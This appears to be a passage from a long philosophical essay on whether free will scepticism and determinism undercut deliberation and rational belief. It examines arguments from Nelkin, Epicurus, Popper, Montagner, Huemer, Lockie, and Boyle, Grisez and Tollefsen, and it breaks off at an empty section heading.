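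The problem lasts longer when Skye doubts that she will keep to her decision. Suppose she promises to visit her mother in two weeks but suspects that she won't go. Most people in this position can tell themselves that they are able to go, even if they end up not going. But Skye thinks that if she doesn't go, she was never able to, so she has made a promise that she suspects is impossible to keep.

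Skye could reply that when she makes plans, "I can go" means only that she would go if she decided to. Chevarie-Cossette answers that if "can" means this, people can often do things they don't do, so leeway scepticism is false. Skye might say that "can" means something different when we judge whether people are responsible. But Chevarie-Cossette regards this as ad hoc, because deliberating and deciding are the clearest ways we exercise our freedom, if we have any.

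The reply is better than this suggests. As Elzein and Pernu explain, philosophers already distinguish two senses of being able to do otherwise. In the weaker sense, a person could have done something if she would have done it had she chosen to. In the stronger sense, she could have done it with the past and the laws of nature exactly as they were. A leeway sceptic can deny the stronger ability and accept the weaker one. Van Inwagen himself illustrates the weaker one. He could stop writing his book and do a little dance, because he would do so if he chose to, whereas Alice could not leave her locked prison cell whatever she chose. He doesn't think this ability is enough for free will. But the difference between these two cases is the distinction that matters when making plans, because it makes sense to deliberate about whether to dance but not about whether to walk through a locked door.

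The argument applies to anyone who denies leeway, rather than to free will sceptics as such. That includes philosophers who think, perhaps because of Frankfurt's cases, that people can be free without leeway. It doesn't include determinists who are compatibilists about leeway, or people who deny free will only because of Strawson's regress argument, which doesn't imply that people have only one option.

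### From a sense of freedom to being free

Even if deliberating does not require a belief in leeway, it might require a belief in some other kind of freedom. Nelkin, in her dissertation *Rational Deliberation and the Sense of Freedom* (1995), argued that it does, and that this proves that we are free:

1. Rational deliberators necessarily have a sense of freedom, because of what it is to be a rational deliberator.
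2. If so, rational deliberators are free.
3. So rational deliberators are free.

Nahmias (2005), in *Freedom and Determinism*, explains that on Nelkin's view deliberators must believe that what they do is up to them in a way that makes them accountable for it, and that this belief comes from seeing themselves as responsive to reasons. This sense of freedom is not a belief that nothing determines our choices. People deliberate in order to act for good reasons, which would make little sense to someone who thought that what she did was not up to her.

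A sceptic who deliberates would then have contradictory beliefs. Nelkin accepts this consequence as the best description of the sceptic's situation. Her view resembles van Inwagen's suspicion about people who deny free will, but it does not depend on any claim about determinism.

The first premise is doubtful if accountability means basic desert. Someone choosing between soup and salad probably has to regard the choice as up to her. It is much less clear that she must also think she could deserve praise or blame for what she does, apart from any good the praise or blame would do. According to Rosell's (2014) review of *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility* (2011), Dana K. Nelkin holds that people are responsible for an action if they act with the ability to recognise good reasons and act on them. A sceptic could agree that deliberators must see themselves as having this ability, but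 deny that it is enough for anyone to deserve blame.

Experience also plays no part in the argument. Daniel Dennett described a deterministic robot, the Mark 1 Deterministic Deliberator, and thought it could deliberate when its deliberation would determine what happened. If a robot like this could deliberate rationally without feeling anything, Nelkin's argument would imply that it was free. Someone who thinks free will requires consciousness would have to reject the argument or claim that only conscious beings can deliberate rationally.

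### Whether an unavoidable belief must be true

Van Inwagen believes in free will but admits that his thought experiments don't show that anyone has it. If people could not survive without believing they are free, evolution would have given them the belief whether or not it was true. Our holding it would then be no evidence for it, and would not even show that it was consistent. He keeps the belief because he cannot give it up and finds it completely implausible that it is an illusion. He also thinks our decisions are undetermined but sometimes up to us, and says he has no idea how this is possible.

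The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid was more confident. He observed that even people who deny free will have a natural conviction that they act freely, and he concluded that the burden of proof was on them. In a passage from her 2011 book that Information Philosopher reproduces, Nelkin considers the objection that this conviction could be like a visual illusion. Two lines of equal length may look unequal to everyone, even people who have measured them. Nelkin replies that such illusions depend on human physiology, whereas we have a sense of freedom because we are rational deliberators. A rational being with a very different body and evolutionary history would have it too, so we can't dismiss it as a human quirk.

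This is why Nelkin thinks the sense of freedom must be accurate. She gives two reasons for her second premise. One is that reason is a guide to the truth, so it could not inevitably lead us to a false view of ourselves. The other is that reason could not put us in a state that fails to respond to reasons. Rational deliberators who were not free would keep their sense of freedom however much evidence they had against it.

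Neither reason is convincing. Reasoning is a guide to the truth when people are trying to find out what is true, but people deliberate to decide what to do, and they often rely on assumptions they have no evidence for. In Chevarie-Cossette's example, someone who decides to have children may assume that she will still be alive in twenty years, without having any belief about when she will die. The assumption is sensible, even though it may turn out to be false. The sceptic also responds to reasons, since the arguments changed her mind about free will. Only how things seem to her when she is making a choice stays the same.

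While you are deliberating, you don't yet know what you will decide, so several futures look open. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* points out that accounts of this kind can explain why we seem free when we deliberate, even if we are not. The explanation could apply to every rational deliberator, whatever its physiology, because any being that is still making up its mind has yet to settle what it will do.

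A few beliefs are true whenever someone holds them. If Tommy, the student who likes radical theses, believes that he has beliefs, he must be right, because that belief is itself one of them. The belief that one is free is different, since a drug or a hypnotist could produce it in someone who isn't free. To show that deliberators are free, one would have to show that deliberating itself involves freedom, whatever deliberators believe about themselves.

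Even the modest belief that Pereboom requires could be partly false. Caruso may need to believe that deliberating makes a difference to which shirt he wears. If Huxley was right about consciousness, the processes in Caruso's brain would make that difference, but his conscious thoughts would not. He would still have to choose a shirt, though, and Huxley's theory would not make it any easier for him, while choosing, to believe that his conscious thoughts were useless.

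## Epicurus's charge that determinists undercut their own reasoning

A determinist who argues for determinism wants other people to accept it because the arguments are good. But if determinism is true, earlier causes settled long ago which side each person would take. Since antiquity, critics have claimed that this would leave nobody, including the determinist, with a reason for believing anything. If they are right, denying free will may defeat itself, even if sceptics can decide what to do without contradicting themselves.

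### Two passages from Epicurus

The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) made the charge in two surviving texts. In one, a short saying, he argues that a man who says everything happens of necessity cannot criticise someone who denies it, because he must admit that the denial happens of necessity too.

The longer text comes from Book 25 of *On Nature*, Epicurus's main work, which survives only in damaged papyri from Herculaneum. Epicurus argues there that the determinist refutes himself by debating, because he assumes that his opponent is "himself responsible for talking nonsense". The determinist can answer that his own arguing is necessary too, and can repeat this answer each time Epicurus presses him. According to Sedley, in *Epicurus' Refutation of Determinism*, Epicurus objected that at every step the determinist still takes credit for reasoning correctly and blames his opponent for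 reasoning badly, rather than objecting to the regress itself. Sedley adds that if the determinist stopped doing this, it is hard to see what grounds he would have left for thinking he was right.

Epicurus also argued that someone who calls all conduct necessary, and can't use the idea to dissuade anyone from anything, has only given conduct a new name. But as Sedley points out, a determinist can regard other people as automata and still try to change what they do, treating her own advice as one more cause of their behavior. She can also offer them evidence, because evidence tends to change people's minds. The harder question is whether people who changed their minds this way would be rational.

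Scholars disagree about whom Epicurus was attacking. Chevarie-Cossette thinks the official target was the Stoics. Sedley thinks it was an unnamed determinist who knowingly applied determinism to his own conduct. He also thinks Epicurus saw the early atomists Leucippus and Democritus as forerunners who had not noticed what their theory implied about themselves.

Whoever the target was, the charge is most troubling for hard determinists. It assumes that reasoning well requires free will. Compatibilists can accept this because they think people have free will even if determinism is true, but hard determinists have to explain how determinism could rule out free will and leave rationality intact. Chevarie-Cossette extends the challenge to free will sceptics in general, since most of them think determinism may be true, and the supposed problem comes from lacking free will.

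But some rational beliefs and acts probably don't require free will. Most people couldn't stop believing that 2 + 2 = 4 if they tried, and the belief is still rational. A heroin addict in treatment who takes the safe dose his doctor gives him acts rationally, even if he couldn't refuse it. So a critic needs to identify something more specific that rational belief requires and that sceptics deny we have.

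### When causes explain a belief completely

The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave a well-known modern version of the charge in 1972. He argued that if physical determinism is true, purely physical conditions explain all our reactions, including the beliefs we think we hold because of arguments, so anyone who thinks that good arguments persuaded them of determinism is deceiving themselves. J. R. Lucas similarly argued in *The Freedom of the Will* (1970) that if determinism were true, we would have to treat the determinist's arguments as conditioned reflexes.

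*Determinism, Freedom, and Self-Referential Arguments* (Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen 1972) discusses James Jordan's version of the argument, which concerns what we could know if determinism were true. Jordan accepted that rational judgements have causes without which they would not occur, but denied that they could have causes sufficient to produce them. He argued that sufficient causes would determine which evidence people trusted and which inferences they accepted, and nothing would ensure that the evidence was good or the inferences valid. People could then reach the truth only by luck, and they would have no way to find out that they had.

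Zaborowski (2025), in *What if Determinism is True?*, concludes that determinism may be true, but that if it is, nobody can know it. The world could be deterministic without contradiction, but the determinist may be self-refuting. Zaborowski recommends taking the opposite view and trying to establish it, because if determinism is false, we may be able to find that out. This is a reason to look for evidence against determinism, but it is not itself evidence. Caruso's account of choosing a shirt also gives us reason to doubt Zaborowski's assumption that nobody really deliberates in a deterministic world.

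### The argument from reasons

Chevarie-Cossette reconstructs Popper's charge as follows:

1. If natural events, not reasons, make people act, then natural events, not reasons, also make people believe things.
2. If natural events, not reasons, make people believe things, nobody's beliefs are rational.
3. So if natural events, not reasons, make people act, nobody can rationally believe in free will scepticism.

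The words "not reasons" mean that reasons have no influence on what we do, because natural events such as the firing of nerves fully account for it. This is the worry behind epiphenomenalism, applied to reasons instead of experiences. Denying reasons any influence might seem to establish free will scepticism quickly, since people who never acted for reasons could hardly be responsible for what they did.

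Chevarie-Cossette thinks the argument is sound. It is hard to deny that reasons play a role in action while accepting that they play one in belief, because the same fact can be a reason for both. The unequal distribution of wealth, for example, is a reason to give to charity and a reason to believe that one should. The same event can also cause both. The Wall Street Crash of 1929 made many people believe that they had lost their fortunes, and it made Roosevelt propose the New Deal.

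Chevarie-Cossette concludes that sceptics should not rely on the claim that we act because of natural events rather than for reasons, because anyone who believed in scepticism on that ground would believe it irrationally. The argument does not show that our reasons do influence us, and it doesn't affect sceptics who accept that people act for reasons but deny free will on other grounds.

### Beliefs that have both causes and reasons

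A common reply to Popper is that a belief can have both a cause and a justification. Chevarie-Cossette attributes this reply to A. J. Ayer and Susan Wolf, and gives the example of someone who thinks that Italian is the most beautiful language. If you ask her why, she might explain how she came to think so by saying that she spent some time in Italy. Or she might justify her belief by saying that Italian is more colourful than other languages, and both answers can be true.

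But the reply is incomplete, because people believe something for a reason only if the reason helps to produce the belief. Suppose her time in Italy would have made her prefer Italian however dull it was, and she thought of its colourfulness only afterwards. Her belief would have a cause and a justification, but she would not hold it because of the justification.

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, whom Boyle and colleagues quote, argued that all beliefs have causes, and that warranted beliefs are those caused by the person's awareness of the evidence. O'Hear (1984), in *Reply to Glassen*, explains how this could work if mental states are brain states. When you realise that one of your beliefs conflicts with the evidence, that realisation is a state of your brain, and it causes you to give the belief up. Your noticing the conflict and what happened in your brain are therefore the same cause.

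This answers Popper if our realisations are brain states, or if they affect what we believe in some other way. Huxley cannot give this answer, because he thought that our conscious states have no effect on what we do. The charge therefore has more force against his theory than against determinism.

Patricia Churchland replied to the charge in *Is Determinism Self-Refuting?* (1981). She argued that determinism implies that our reasoning is caused, not that we never reason. She compared the charge with a defence of vitalism, the old theory that living things are alive because they contain a vital spirit. A vitalist might say that if there were no vital spirit, as the critics claim, the critics would be dead and couldn't argue. But this assumes that nothing else could explain life, which the critics deny. Similarly, the charge against determinists assumes that a belief with sufficient causes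 can't be rational, which determinists deny.

In *Two Recent Self-Referential Arguments*, Smith objects that Churchland describes her opponents as if they thought free acts had no causes, when they need only deny that earlier causes are sufficient. The correction is fair and fits Jordan's view, but it doesn't save the charge. Smith agrees with Churchland that her opponents beg the question, because they still have to show independently that reasoning can't have sufficient causes.

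### A calculator that adds correctly

The best-known counterexample to the charge is a computer, which can obey the laws of physics and the laws of logic at once. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane argued in 1932 that if his opinions were the result of chemical processes in his brain, the laws of chemistry would determine them, not the laws of logic. He withdrew the argument in 1954. Popper accepted in *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*, a section of *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), that the computer counterexample defeats Haldane's argument as it stands.

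An old adding machine might have one wheel for tens and one for units, each numbered from 0 to 9. To add 26 to 17, you set the wheels to 1 and 7, then turn the units wheel six places, to 3. As it passes from 9 to 0, a tooth pushes the tens wheel from 1 to 2. You then turn the tens wheel two places, to 4, and the machine shows 43. Every movement has a sufficient mechanical cause, and the answer is correct.

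It is not correct by luck, either, because if you had turned the units wheel seven places, the machine would have shown 44. A second machine whose wheels had rusted solid at 43 would also give an answer that had sufficient causes and happened to be correct, but it would show 43 whatever you tried to add. Only the first machine's answer depends on the numbers. Jordan was therefore wrong to think that a belief with sufficient causes could be true only by luck. People who would have believed something else given different evidence are like the working machine, whereas a victim of brainwashing is more like the rusty one.

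Still, the working machine lacks something that a person doing the sum has. Popper emphasised that human minds designed the machine to follow the rules of logic. Nobody designed our brains, though natural selection and teaching can explain why we reason fairly well. This explanation is more convincing for counting than for philosophy, since mistaken views about determinism have probably had little effect on survival. But this doubt about philosophical reasoning applies to everyone whose brain evolved, whether or not their thoughts have sufficient causes.

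Another difference is that people can notice their mistakes. If the tooth that moves the tens wheel breaks off, the machine shows 33, and nothing in it detects the error. A person can subtract 26 from 33, get 7 instead of 17, and conclude that something has gone wrong. Jordan thought people could not recognise their mistakes if determinism were true. But engineers could build a machine that did this subtraction and rang a bell when the numbers did not match.

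O'Hear argues that people whose beliefs all have sufficient causes could start from observations everyone agrees on and find out whose methods lead to correct predictions. O'Hear's opponent, Peter Glassen, would say that they were also determined to accept the results. That is true, but people whose thoughts were undetermined would also have to rely on their own judgement when checking that judgement.

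Popper asked by what standard a faulty computer is wrong. Other computers and logic textbooks can also contain errors, so he concluded that the standards of logic are not physical things. He may have been right, but this is an objection to materialism, the view that everything is physical, not to determinism. A machine whose movements all have sufficient causes can still conform to an abstract rule.

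The most important difference is that the adding machine doesn't understand the sum. It has no beliefs, so it can't believe anything for a reason. The machine shows that a deterministic process can reliably give correct answers, but not that such a process can amount to reasoning. To reason, it would at least need beliefs that guided its thought and action, which Semler thinks even a robot without feelings could have. If rational belief also requires experience, as Mogensen considers possible, the machine would need that too. Neither obviously requires a break in the chain of causes, and wheels that sometimes slipped at random would only make the machine less reliable.

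Popper thought that people whose beliefs were determined would still lack something, because they would not freely judge the arguments for those beliefs to be sound. O'Hear replies that believing is not much like acting freely, because the better the evidence for something, the less choice we seem to have about whether to believe it. Someone who has followed a proof can't decide to doubt the result, and we don't think this makes the belief irrational.

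### The argument from sourcehood

O'Hear grants that in a deterministic world there would be a sense in which it was not up to us whether we were rational. This is the starting point for the other argument that Chevarie-Cossette reconstructs:

1. If people are not adequate sources of what they do, they are not adequate sources of what they believe either.
2. People who are not adequate sources of what they believe do not believe anything rationally.
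3. So if people are not adequate sources of what they do, nobody can rationally believe in free will scepticism.

The argument is aimed at sceptics who accept that we act for reasons but deny that the reasons are fully ours. A child soldier may fight willingly, but he did not choose the commitments that make him fight. Sceptics like Strawson think none of us ultimately made ourselves, so none of us is the source of our conduct in the way responsibility requires. The same seems true of our beliefs, since we can trace them to teachers, books and brains we did not create.

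The second premise is plausible because rational people base their beliefs on their own evidence. Chevarie-Cossette gives the example of Inspector Japp, from Agatha Christie's detective stories. Suppose there is an earring at a murder scene but Japp doesn't believe there is. It would be irrational for him to conclude from the earring that the killer is a woman, because the earring isn't part of his evidence until he finds out about it.

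But the two premises use "source" in different senses. Strawson's regress arises because he thinks responsibility requires us to be the source of whatever made us act. Rational belief does not require this. Once Japp sees the earring, he can draw conclusions from it, even though he is not responsible for having good eyesight or for being in the room. Some philosophers think justification ends in things that are evident by themselves, and others think beliefs can support one another within a coherent whole. On either view, people can believe something rationally without having made themselves.

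So the argument fails, but Chevarie-Cossette thinks sceptics should concede to compatibilists that people act for their own reasons in the same sense that they believe for their own reasons. Sceptics then have to explain why this kind of sourcehood is enough for rational belief but not for responsibility. They can say that blaming people harms them, and that deserving harm requires more control than being reasonable does. A compatibilist could reply that we also criticise people for careless reasoning without asking whether they made themselves careless.

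### Determinism and the risk of error

Montagner's December 2025 preprint, *Epistemic Risk and the Transcendental Case Against Determinism*, restates the charge as one about the risk of error. It develops a remark by the physicist Nicolas Gisin that without free will we might live in a world where objects tend to fly upwards, but be programmed to look only when they are falling. Determinism would not guarantee such deception, but Montagner argues that it would make the risk of error too high for us to know some of the things we seem to know.

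The argument compares our world with other possible worlds, or ways things could have been. Montagner calls a belief *vulnerable* if it is false in a large enough share of the worlds where the same person forms it by the same method at the same time. It is *risky* if it is false in a large enough share of those worlds that are very close to ours. If a clock is so fragile that it is broken in 99 per cent of the relevant worlds, your belief about the time is vulnerable. But if you have good reason to think the clock is working, the worlds where it is broken are not close, so you can still know what time it is.

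To measure how close two worlds are, Montagner looks only at differences in the facts on which the outcome depends. A difference between alternatives that have no natural order, such as heads and tails, counts as a single small step, however much follows from it. The argument can then be put like this:

1. The initial state of the universe is either necessary or random.
2. If determinism is true, everything depends on that state alone, so all possible worlds are a single step apart and therefore very close.
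3. If all possible worlds are very close, every vulnerable belief is risky.
4. No risky belief is knowledge.
5. Some vulnerable beliefs are knowledge.
6. So determinism is false.

Montagner used a computer to check that the conclusion follows, so determinists have to reject one of the premises.

The adding machine helps to show which. The belief that 17 and 26 make 43 is true in every possible world, so it isn't vulnerable and the argument doesn't affect it. Suppose a shopkeeper uses the machine to add up the day's takings and concludes that she made £43. If the machine is sturdy, she would rarely be wrong, so this belief isn't vulnerable either. The argument applies only if the machine is like the fragile clock. Then, if determinism is true, she doesn't know what she made, even if she has just tested the machine and it is working perfectly, because the worlds where it is broken are very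 close.

This is hard to believe. Suppose another shopkeeper has an identical machine and has tested it just as carefully, but lives in a universe where some choices are undetermined. On Montagner's account, she might know her takings when the first shopkeeper does not, although they have the same evidence and equally good machines.

The second premise seems to be the problem, because it treats all differences in the universe's initial state as equally large. Montagner supports the premise with an example in which one ball will fall if a coin lands heads, and another will fall if a particular law of nature has held since the beginning of the universe. A different law would be a much bigger change than a different toss, yet the two balls seem to be at equal risk. But determinists can say that what matters to the shopkeeper is how easily her machine could have broken, given how it was made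 and how she has treated it. Montagner acknowledges that the argument would not work if closeness were simply similarity, because worlds are equally similar whether or not determinism is true. The extra risk therefore seems to come from how Montagner measures closeness, not from determinism.

### Beliefs we would have no reason to hold if they were true

Epicurus's strategy depends on a general principle that Chevarie-Cossette (2018) defends in *Self-Defeating Beliefs and Misleading Reasons*. We have no reason to believe a claim if we know that, were it true, we would have no reason to believe it. For example, if you were a plant, you would have no reason to believe you were one. You know this, so you have no reason to believe you are a plant.

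The philosopher Bart Streumer accepts that if there are no reasons at all, there is no reason to believe the theory that there are none. But the theory might be false, and people can have good reasons to believe false things, as scholars before Galileo had for accepting Aristotle's physics.

Chevarie-Cossette replies that we are not in those scholars' position, because they did not know that their reasons were misleading. We know there could be a reason to believe Streumer's theory only if the theory were false, so any reason we had for it would be misleading. Similarly, if you have to undo a slotted screw and know that you will get either a crosshead screwdriver or none, it is unreasonable to expect to succeed.

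One might object that a misleading reason can still be a weak reason. If a newspaper reports a flood in your area and a more reliable website reports sunshine, you may still have some reason, though not enough, to think it is raining. Chevarie-Cossette answers that this makes little difference, because it is still unreasonable to believe something when you know your reasons for it are misleading at best.

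So Epicurus's strategy is legitimate, but anyone who uses it has to know that the belief would be unsupported if it were true. The view that physical causes leave no room for reasons meets this condition, but determinism itself meets it only if some other argument shows that determinism rules out rational belief. Arguments from our duties as thinkers try to show this.

Chevarie-Cossette also warns sceptics against accepting that their belief defeats itself and consoling themselves that it may still be true. Scepticism was attractive because it seemed to give strong reasons to think that some of our institutions are unjustified and some of our attitudes irrational. A sceptic who admitted having no reason to be a sceptic would have to give up those criticisms.

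## Huemer's and Lockie's arguments from "ought implies can"

Arguments from our duties as thinkers rely on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that no one has a duty to do something they can't do. If you can't swim, you have no duty to swim out to a drowning child, though you may have a duty to call for help. If determinism is true, it seems that people can do only what they actually do. If people also have duties about what to believe or how to reason, these claims together might lead to a conclusion that determinists cannot accept.

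### Huemer's eight steps

The American philosopher Michael Huemer thought of his argument as a student. Journals rejected it about fifteen times before he published a short version in 2009, in a book on philosophy and science fiction. His target is hard determinism, which he takes to imply that there is only ever one thing a person can do:

1. We should believe only the truth.
2. If a person should do something, they can do it.
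3. If determinism is true, then whatever a person can do, they do.
4. So if determinism is true, people do whatever they should do.
5. So if determinism is true, we believe only the truth.
6. Huemer believes that he has free will.
7. So if determinism is true, it is true that Huemer has free will.
8. So determinism is false.

The argument is valid. Step 4 combines premises 2 and 3, step 5 applies the result to the duty to believe only the truth, and step 7 applies step 5 to Huemer. Nobody disputes step 6. Step 8 follows only because hard determinists hold that determinism and free will cannot both be true, and a compatibilist would see nothing contradictory in step 7. So whether the argument succeeds depends on the first three premises.

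But those premises already imply step 5, that if determinism is true, nobody has a false belief. Any false belief, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, would therefore refute determinism just as well as Huemer's belief in free will does. Free will plays no special part in the argument, except that hard determinists must already regard Huemer's belief in it as false. Premises 2 and 3 also imply that if determinism is true, nobody does anything they shouldn't, so a single promise broken out of laziness would refute determinism too.

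The tourist example shows how much the first premise claims, since it would be remarkable if her mistake could settle whether the laws of nature fix a single future. The premise implies that she should not have had her belief. Given the other premises, it follows that she could have avoided it even with the past and the laws exactly as they were, which is possible only if determinism is false.

Suppose a notice in a courtroom says that everyone should stand when the judge enters. We would conclude that the notice doesn't apply to a man in a wheelchair, not that he can stand. To argue from a duty to an ability, as Huemer does, one needs a reason to think that the duty applies to the person, and finding one requires considering what the person can do.

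The first premise is also doubtful for a reason unrelated to determinism. Probably nobody can avoid all false beliefs, so if "ought" implies "can", nobody has a duty to. Huemer has also stated the argument with a narrower premise, that we should refrain from believing falsehoods about free will. This is more plausible, because people can often suspend judgement about a single question. But a similar premise about the capital of Australia would be just as plausible, so the argument would still imply that the tourist's mistake refutes determinism.

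### Huemer's replies to his critics

One objection is that the first premise begs the question, because a determinist would deny that anyone should ever do anything. Huemer answers that anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to reject a premise. An argument begs the question only if the reason for accepting a premise depends on the conclusion, and his reason for the first premise is that all rational thought presupposes it.

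This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but the presupposition may be narrower than he needs. While you are deciding whether determinism is true, you may have to assume that you yourself should try to get the answer right. You need not assume that everyone who has ever been wrong should have avoided the mistake. Also, an assumption can be unavoidable and still be false, as with the belief that one is free.

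Another objection is that "should" has a moral sense in the second premise and a different sense, concerning belief, in the first. Huemer doubts that the word has several senses, and maintains that in any sense it would be wrong to say that people should do the impossible. But Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen (1976), in *Free Choice Established*, discuss an apparent counterexample, "The roses ought to bloom in the spring". A rose that doesn't bloom is a poor specimen, but nobody thinks it could have chosen to bloom. If a false belief is defective in a similar way, then the first premise is true, but it doesn't follow that the believer could have avoided the belief.

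Huemer could reply that he is talking about what people should do, not about roses, but Chevarie-Cossette also has examples about people. A dean may have a professional obligation to attend a meeting even if a car accident keeps him away. A guest should show appreciation for a meal even if an allergy sends her running to the bathroom. Both have good excuses, but it is natural to say they failed to do something their roles required.

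The word "can" is a bigger problem. Huemer makes the third premise true by definition, so "can" must have its strict sense there, in which a person can do only what is possible given the actual past and the laws of nature. The second premise must use the same sense. But when we say that a lifeguard should have saved a swimmer, we usually check only that she was awake, close enough and a good swimmer. In this weaker sense, the tourist could have believed the truth, because she would have believed it if she had looked at a map. Determinism doesn't rule out abilities of this kind, so the third premise is false in the weaker sense.

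Elzein (2020), in *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation*, also doubts that "ought" implies "can" in the sense that determinism threatens, but grants it for the sake of argument. Vranas (2018), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, defends one version of the principle but thinks that many other interpretations of its terms make it indefensible.

Someone might also object that we should believe what our evidence best supports, whether or not it is true. Huemer replies that his argument would then show that if determinism is true, the evidence best supports belief in free will, which determinists would hardly welcome. But this result is weaker, because a well-supported belief in free will could still be false. Determinism would be like Tommy's belief that he will acquire no justified beliefs that day, which might be true although he has no good reason to hold it. To show that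 determinism is false, Huemer would now need an example of an unjustified belief, and he would not want to say that his own belief in free will is unjustified.

Finally, critics say that duties to believe make no sense because we don't control our beliefs. No one can believe at will that they are a giraffe, for example. Huemer answers that this shows only that people can't believe something against conclusive evidence. They may still be able to refrain from believing things without good evidence, which is all the first premise requires. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on the ordinary sense of "able" and doesn't show that people could refrain with the past and the laws of nature held fixed.

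### Lockie's duty to reason well

Robert Lockie, a philosopher at the University of West London, avoids some of these problems by arguing that our duties concern how we inquire. He agrees that we have no direct control over our beliefs. But in *How could we rationally suppose that we lack free will?*, a summary of his 2018 book *Free Will and Epistemology*, he argues that we have considerable control over slow, deliberate thinking, in which we can direct our attention, make plans and check our work. On his view, a belief is justified in one important sense if the person who holds it has reasoned as they ought. The basic duty is to aim at the truth, not to reach it.

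His example is a detective who flatters his way into leading a murder investigation. The detective seals the crime scene too late, contaminates the DNA evidence and hardly reads the witness statements. He comes to believe sincerely that a suspect is guilty. Even if he couldn't help believing this by then, he is unjustified because he investigated so badly.

Zanetti (2019), in *Determinism and Judgment*, sets out Lockie's argument in steps like these:

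1. If determinism is true, nobody can reason otherwise than they do.
2. People can be unjustified only if they could have reasoned otherwise.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody is unjustified.
4. If nobody is unjustified, nobody is justified either.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody is justified in believing it.

Step 2 relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can". If the detective had been unable to investigate any better, he would have had no duty to do so, and he would not be unjustified in Lockie's sense.

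Lockie's conclusion is more modest than Huemer's. As Kearns notes in a review of *Free Will and Epistemology*, none of Lockie's arguments against determinism shows that it is false. They show at most that if it is true, we are not justified in believing it, or that there is nothing we ought to do. Lockie could have followed Huemer and argued from a single case that determinism is false, because the detective ought to have sealed the crime scene sooner and therefore could have done so. But that argument would have been open to the objection about the courtroom notice.

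### Being able not to

Elzein and Pernu think arguments like Lockie's have a gap. If determinism is true and "ought" implies "can" in the strict sense, a determinist could not have reached any other conclusion, so it is not true that she ought to have reached another one. She can accept this, since anyone with decisive reasons for a conclusion thinks it would be wrong to draw the opposite one. To show that she is not justified in the conclusion she did reach, Lockie needs the further principle that "ought" implies "able not to", which means that people have a duty to do something only if they can fail to do it.

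This principle is much less plausible. You probably couldn't hold your hand in a flame for five minutes, but you still ought not to. People who can't doubt a simple sum are still justified in believing it. Many people could not bring themselves to murder anyone, but they still have a duty not to. Elzein and Pernu explain the difference by suggesting that "ought implies can" is attractive because demanding the impossible is unreasonable. Demanding something unavoidable may be pointless, but it isn't unreasonable in the same way.

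One could also try to close the gap by claiming that people have a duty to do something only if they would be responsible for doing it, and that responsibility requires leeway. Elzein and Pernu reply with the example of a five-year-old whose parents tell her not to touch a live electrical cable. She may be too young to be responsible for obeying, but her parents are right that she ought not to touch it, because it would give her a shock. If she works out that 5 × 5 = 25, she ought to believe it because the mathematics supports it, whether or not she deserves any credit.

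Lockie's own reason for step 4 is that "justified" and "unjustified" are a pair, like "red" and "not red". Someone who can't make sense of something not being red can't use the word "red" either. But as Elzein and Pernu point out, the determinist can make sense of unjustified reasoning. She can imagine a world in which people break their duties as thinkers, even if nobody in this world does. She can also tell strong evidence from weak, which is what matters in practice, and she could do this even if she never believed anything on weak evidence.

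Ishtiyaque Haji, who thinks determinism rules out all moral duties, has a different argument for "able not to". Suppose our duty is to bring about the best future we can. The sun will rise tomorrow in every future open to us, including the best one, so we seem to have a duty to make the sun rise. Haji avoids this absurd result by saying we have a duty to bring something about only if we can also prevent it. Elzein suggests a simpler remedy, limiting our duties to outcomes that depend on what we intend. The sunrise doesn't depend on our intentions, but refraining from murder does, even for someone who could not bring herself to commit it.

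Some philosophers still defend the stronger claim. *Obligation Incompatibilism and Blameworthiness* (2021) presents an argument that determinism excludes all moral obligation. The argument relies on the principles that "ought" implies "can" and that an act is impermissible if and only if one ought not to do it. Panagiotou argues in a thesis that one must have alternatives to be subject to reasons at all. Anyone who accepts such a view has to explain away examples like the flame and the simple sum.

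### Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen on rational norms

Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen had tried to show that the norms of reasoning presuppose the ability to do otherwise. Their opponent claims that it is more reasonable to deny that anyone can make a free choice. To support this claim, the opponent must appeal to some norm about what it is reasonable to believe, such as that we should take appearances at face value unless we have a reason not to.

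They distinguish four kinds of norm that could hold in a world without free choice, and argue that none of them would help the opponent:

- **Norms about what is normal**, as when roses ought to bloom in spring. These could show that belief in free choice is unusual, but not that it is unreasonable.
- **Norms that come from a creative work**, as when the red at the top of a painting ought to be more intense. These could show that one side has written duller books.
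- **Norms of logic**, which exclude only incoherent views, and belief in free choice is coherent.
- **Norms about means to an end**, as when you ought to fly if you want to reach Chicago quickly. These apply only to people who share the end.

To illustrate the last kind, they imagine a social scientist who thinks that denying free choice weakens people's sense of responsibility, and who wants theories to be socially useful as well as accurate. The opponent can't call this person unreasonable merely by pointing to goals the person doesn't share.

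They conclude that the opponent needs a norm that applies whatever one's goals are and that favours one of two open alternatives. They argue that such a norm can be in force only if people can both follow it and break it, which requires free choice. If it can be rational to deny free choice, then, the norm is in force and the denial is false. If the norm is not in force, nobody can rationally deny free choice, and trying to do so is self-defeating.

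They acknowledge that this doesn't yet show that anyone is free, because the norm might be an illusion. So they add that norms of reasoning seem to apply to us, and that we should accept appearances unless we have reason to doubt them. They argue that nobody could have a reason to doubt this appearance, since a reason to deny free choice would presuppose the norm. They regard belief in free choice as about as secure as belief in an external world.

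The dilemma avoids the gap in Lockie's argument only by assuming the missing premise, since its requirement that people be able to break the norm is a version of "ought" implies "able not to". Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen would say that this requirement follows from the fact that both alternatives are open, since both views about free choice are coherent and some people hold each. But this shows only that each view is open to someone, not that the same person could have held either one given exactly the same past. They also accept that the norms of logic apply to people who can't choose to break them. If someone who has followed a proof still has reason to accept the result, it is hard to see why someone who has seen overwhelming evidence should need to be able to ignore it.

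In a review of *Free Choice*, the book that contains the argument, Bartlett (1979) makes a different complaint. Bartlett claims the concept of free choice excludes conditions that people must meet to refer to acts of choosing, so the book undermines itself. Bartlett thinks the concept of determinism has the same defect, so the complaint, even if correct, would not help the determinist.

### Duties that nobody breaks

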